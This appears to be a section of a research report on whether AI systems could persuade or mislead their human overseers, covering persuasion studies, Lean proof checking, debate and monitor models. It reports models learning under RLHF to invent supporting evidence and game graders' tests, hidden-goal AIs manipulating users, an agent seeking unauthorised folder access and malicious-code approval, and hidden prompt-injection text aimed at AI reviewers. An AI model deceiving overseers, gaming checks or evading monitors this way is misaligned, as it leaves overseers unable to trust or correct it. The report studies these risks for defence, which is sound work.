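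Their own figures support this only weakly. On the minimum wage, OpenAI's newer model was 2.8 points more persuasive than its older one, Anthropic's was 0.8 points more, and Google's was 0.5 points less. Grok 4 fell by 2 points even though it was the same model in both experiments. Differences of this size may therefore reflect changes between the experiments, which used different mixtures of arguments and listeners. Grok 4 was also the least persuasive model overall, although it had recently achieved an outstanding score on a difficult academic exam.

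The two large British projects give a similar impression. The most persuasive standard model in spring 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the models in the 2025–26 contest moved them by about 13. The issues and instructions differed, so the comparison could hide or exaggerate a small improvement. But persuasion saw nothing like the improvement in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with research to solving famous open problems in a period not much longer than the gap between the two projects.

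### Personalised messages

Many people expected AI to be most dangerous when it could tailor its arguments to each listener, and one early experiment seemed to confirm this. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 82% higher than in debates between people, though the plausible range was wide, from 26% to 161%. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

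The much larger 2025 experiments found a smaller effect from personalising arguments. They tested three methods, including special training on listeners' political views and backgrounds. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Wachowiak and colleagues gave an AI with a hidden goal its users' personality scores and their answers to questions about what they knew. This made no significant difference in any of the four decisions studied, although with only 120 participants the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

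In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing an AI's personality or emotional language affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on their donations.

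One reason for these mixed results may be that a chatbot can answer the objection a listener has just typed without knowing the listener's age or politics, so a profile may add little. The experiments also used shallow information, such as a questionnaire or a short statement of opinion. An AI assistant that had read two years of an overseer's messages would know much more about them. Nobody has shown that this would make it much more persuasive, but small effects from a questionnaire don't rule it out.

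### Trust over several conversations

Most experiments involve one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas an overseer works with the same system every day. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens as people gain experience. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered again. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

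Participants adjusted well when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, following the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart, and they followed the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

The participants mostly trusted the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes, which changes the argument that an AI could gain influence by building up a good record. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants followed AI advice 83% of the time and human advice 65% of the time. A good record also helped AI more than the human advisers. An overseer may therefore start with too much trust, and can correct it only where somebody finds out whether the system was right.

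The questions were deliberately hard. In an earlier trial, people got only 47% right, no better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and that people who enjoy hard thinking resisted best. In an earlier experiment on political opinions, such people instead shifted their views more than others did. Companies would be unwise to choose overseers based on either result.

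Familiarity also changes how people see AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, while whether it remembered their earlier conversations mattered less.

### Extrapolating to a superintelligence

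The experiments described here could not test a superintelligence, since none exists, and their conditions were unlike those of an attempt to get past an overseer. Most measured paid volunteers' opinions about policies after a chat with a stranger, when changing their minds had no consequences. An overseer may have a rule to follow, colleagues to ask and a reason for suspicion. People also seem to change their opinions less on questions they care about. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, far less than AI typically moved opinions on British policy.

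Other differences would help the AI, which could spend months with an overseer instead of 14 minutes and offer them real benefits. It might also use a voice, although nobody knows whether speaking would help AI more than it would help people. Experiments in which participants act as overseers are a better guide to the combined effect of these differences.

The contest with the experts supports the view that AI could become superhuman at persuasion. It shows that current AI already persuades better than some of the best human persuaders in at least one ordinary form of communication. In the charity experiment, which involved real money, AI raised three times as much as professionals asking for the same charity. Both results are evidence against the idea that human skill marks the limit of persuasion.

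Sceptics can point out that AI only tied with humans when slowed to human speed, and that its persuasiveness rises slowly with computing power. If AI's lead comes from the number of claims it makes, that lead will also be limited by how many claims a listener can absorb. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling in the number of claims. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take more than 500 claims in one conversation. The listener would have to absorb nearly 40 a minute, and a more intelligent AI could not make them read faster.

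A superintelligence would therefore need to say more persuasive things, not just say more. It might know which fact would change a particular person's mind, or recognise when that person was ready to agree. The slowed AI could have shown this kind of skill, and it did only as well as the coached debaters. That is good evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about a system that understood people far better than any debater does.

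## Whether people can check a system that outthinks them

A warned and trained overseer should be harder to persuade than most people in the persuasion experiments. But those people were discussing policies they could understand, whereas an overseer may have to judge work that no human could have produced. The system's persuasiveness hardly matters if the overseer can test that work directly, but otherwise they have to rely on the system's own account of it.

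### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people need several minutes with a pencil to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works even if the answer came from a liar. A superintelligence could factorise far larger numbers, but it couldn't make 83 × 98 equal 8,051. Completed sudokus are also easier to check than to solve, and so are railway timetables that must never put two trains on the same stretch of track at once.

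Checking an answer can also be much harder than producing it. Anyone can claim that a program has no security flaws, but confirming it means considering everything an attacker might try. Even a thousand passed tests don't prove that the program is sound. Checking protects overseers only when they can confirm a right answer with reasonable effort and without trusting whoever supplied it.

### Computer-checked proofs

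Mathematics is the best real example, though even before AI, some proofs were too long for people to check fully. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, that combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of work the referees still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

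Lean, a programming language, makes such checks possible. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic, and it rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of the author's confident tone or good reputation.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after Alpöge announced it. People can therefore rely on the proof without reading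 it or trusting its author, and an overseer would want to be able to do the same with an AI's work.

People still need to trust the proof checker. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that had let through a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of a well-known conjecture, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A system trying to deceive its overseers would have good reason to look for similar bugs. Programmers have written several versions of Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, in different languages, and running a proof through more than one makes an undetected fault less likely.

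Most AI mathematics doesn't come with proofs that software can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a tired reader can miss but a proof checker catches. The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

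Three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, but that is weak evidence that the rest were sound, because experts had hardly begun to examine them. The guide to the manuscripts alone ran to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

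A developer's confidence in its AI's answer is a poor substitute for checking it. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. Experts later found a mistake in an attempt the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

### What the theorem says

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that provably never sends customer data to outsiders, and the formal statement defines an outsider as anyone not on a certain list. If the list wrongly includes an advertising firm, the program can send customer data to that firm even though the proof is valid.

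The written explanation that accompanies a proof needs its own check as well. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone told only that "the proof passed Lean" would have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

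The same thing happened on a much larger scale with OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis and colleagues found steps where the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, or reaches a bound by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the code can't confirm it. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

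Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical language into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case, so a perfect automatic translator is impossible. But people can still read a particular statement carefully and agree on what it means.

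Five physicists examined OpenAI's October 2026 result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, and judged that the proof settled the first half of a famous prize problem. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the problem's official description excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI's model produced, unless further results accompany it. This objection could be right even if the proof contains no errors, because it concerns what the problem requires.

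With a formal proof, the overseer therefore only has to understand a much shorter set of definitions instead of reading a million lines, which gives a persuasive system far less opportunity to mislead them. But understanding the definitions takes expertise, and experts can disagree about them.

### Decisions that nobody can check

Most of an overseer's important decisions have no formal statement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) separate objective questions, such as whether an experiment contains a coding mistake, from questions of attitude, such as whether a whole field of research is promising. A decision often involves both, and a person's attitudes can affect how they answer the objective questions. For example, an overseer who believes a line of research is hopeless may not look hard for the mistake that made it seem so.

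A system's advice about research priorities is especially hard to check because nobody sees the results of projects a company didn't pursue. If a system recommends dropping a safety project and the company agrees, the company never gets the results that could have shown the advice was bad.

Forecasts eventually get tested, but often too late or too rarely. Suppose a system forecasts a 1% chance that each deployment of a new tool will cause a serious accident, and the true figure is 3%. The chance of no accident in 50 deployments is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. An overseer who watched 50 deployments go smoothly could become more confident in a forecast that understated the risk by a factor of three.

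Judging whether a system is safe is harder still, because the judgement covers situations nobody has tried. Overseers can run tests, but they must choose the tests and interpret the results, and for a very complex system they may need the system's help with both. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a potential "dependency trap", because people most want AI's help where human judgement is weak, but they need human judgement to know whether the AI is still reliable there.

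### People grading answers they can't verify

Developers already rely on this kind of human judgement to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

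Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models on reading questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The reading model went through two versions of the training, one based on ratings of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots.

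| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of them more. In the first row, the graders did worse than chance. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The reading model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the graders' tests without being correct.

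The programming result is better evidence of weak checks than of persuasion. Graders wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest available tests as the training reward, to stand in for human approval. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem and exposed the faulty programs. The reading task also allowed only three minutes for passages that would take most people far longer to read. Overseers would probably do better if their company gave them a whole afternoon.

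Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and told them that the AI was usually but not always right. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could question a chatbot. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's answer was right on three of the four.

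The participants started at 55% accuracy and reached 71% after talking to the chatbot, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answers. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot had been wrong. Judging by the overall figures, they also got about 18% of the questions wrong where it had been right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. That shows skill at cross-examination, but the chatbot was GPT-3.5, and a more capable system would contradict itself less often.

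In a second study, participants checked a model's longer answers by searching the internet, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. This is worrying because a careful overseer would be expected to do an outside search.

An earlier experiment found that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that this was probably in part because participants already knew some answers that the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People improved on AI's results mainly where they were already better than AI.

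Human ratings can be unreliable even when no AI is trying to influence them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most don't report how much their raters agreed. Developers who don't measure agreement can't tell how much of their safety training relies on raters' guesses.

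### Two AI systems arguing in front of a judge

One proposal for helping people judge is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side should tend to win even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with five experiments and 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had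 three turns of up to 100 words.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, arguing for an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right, made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain might have come from people guessing again. The two groups finished only about nine points apart. Debate probably helps, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is a very weak safeguard.

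Groups did better when people voted independently. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Discussion added nothing, which suggests that a company should collect its overseers' verdicts before they discuss them. Confidence also helped identify correct judgements. People were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only about a quarter of judgements met that threshold. An organisation could act only on those judgements if it was willing to leave most questions undecided.

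*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat a single adviser when people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. The largest gain, 15.2%, was among people who already held mainstream beliefs and arguably needed the least help. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped most reliably when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate hasn't consistently beaten judges who answered the question directly.

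Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would save time, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but cut that of a small open model, Gemma 3, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Seven copies of the same model also don't provide seven independent opinions. When they discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels that mixed models and personas, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

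Debate also depends on the honest side being able to show where the other side went wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the safety case for training AI through debate requires assumptions about obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for anyone to locate the flaw. Carro and colleagues cite work in which models trained by debate improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They cite other work in which debate training reduced this kind of cheating compared with a standard method, so the effect seems to depend on how developers set up the training.

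### A second AI watching the conversation

A second AI could instead warn the overseer during the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues, whose coding agent tried to gain access to people's home folders, tested such an AI, which they call a warden. It reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it suspects manipulation, but it can't block messages or decide for the user.

In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, what files to share, which strategy to present to a board and where to invest. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four, chosen at random. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden, a second model that monitored it, and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, though the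 hiring result could be due to chance. The warden was weaker than the model it monitored, which matters because the newest system will often have no equal available to monitor it.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Where manipulation is rare, this harm could easily outweigh the benefit. If 10 out of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, a warden with these average effects would prevent three or four bad decisions and interfere with about 85 good ones. A company might well switch it off. But the interference was sometimes harmless or even useful. In the file-sharing task, people who refused an honest request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. For a decision as serious as giving a dangerous system access to a server, many needless refusals would be acceptable.

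Even with a warden, the AI succeeded almost a third of the time. The warden can also become a target, because it has to read whatever the other system writes. People have already tried something similar on AI reviewers. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a published paper included an instruction for any AI reading it to review it favourably, in tiny text the same colour as the surrounding graph. The publisher retracted the paper. A capable system could be much subtler, and in December 2026 AISI reported that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

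### Overseers as targets

Levy and colleagues point out that researchers studying how to control untrustworthy AI generally treat human oversight as scarce but reliable, and neglect the possibility that a system will try to influence its overseers. There is also little direct evidence about trained staff who know a system might be trying to mislead them.

In July 2026, an Anthropic agent tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code, but failed because people were vigilant. This shows that an alert person can stop a leading model, though one failure is little evidence of how the next attempt will go. Levy and colleagues at the safety research organisation FAR.AI surveyed eight researchers about the danger of AI persuading people to weaken their control over it. The researchers disagreed widely about where the risk was greatest.
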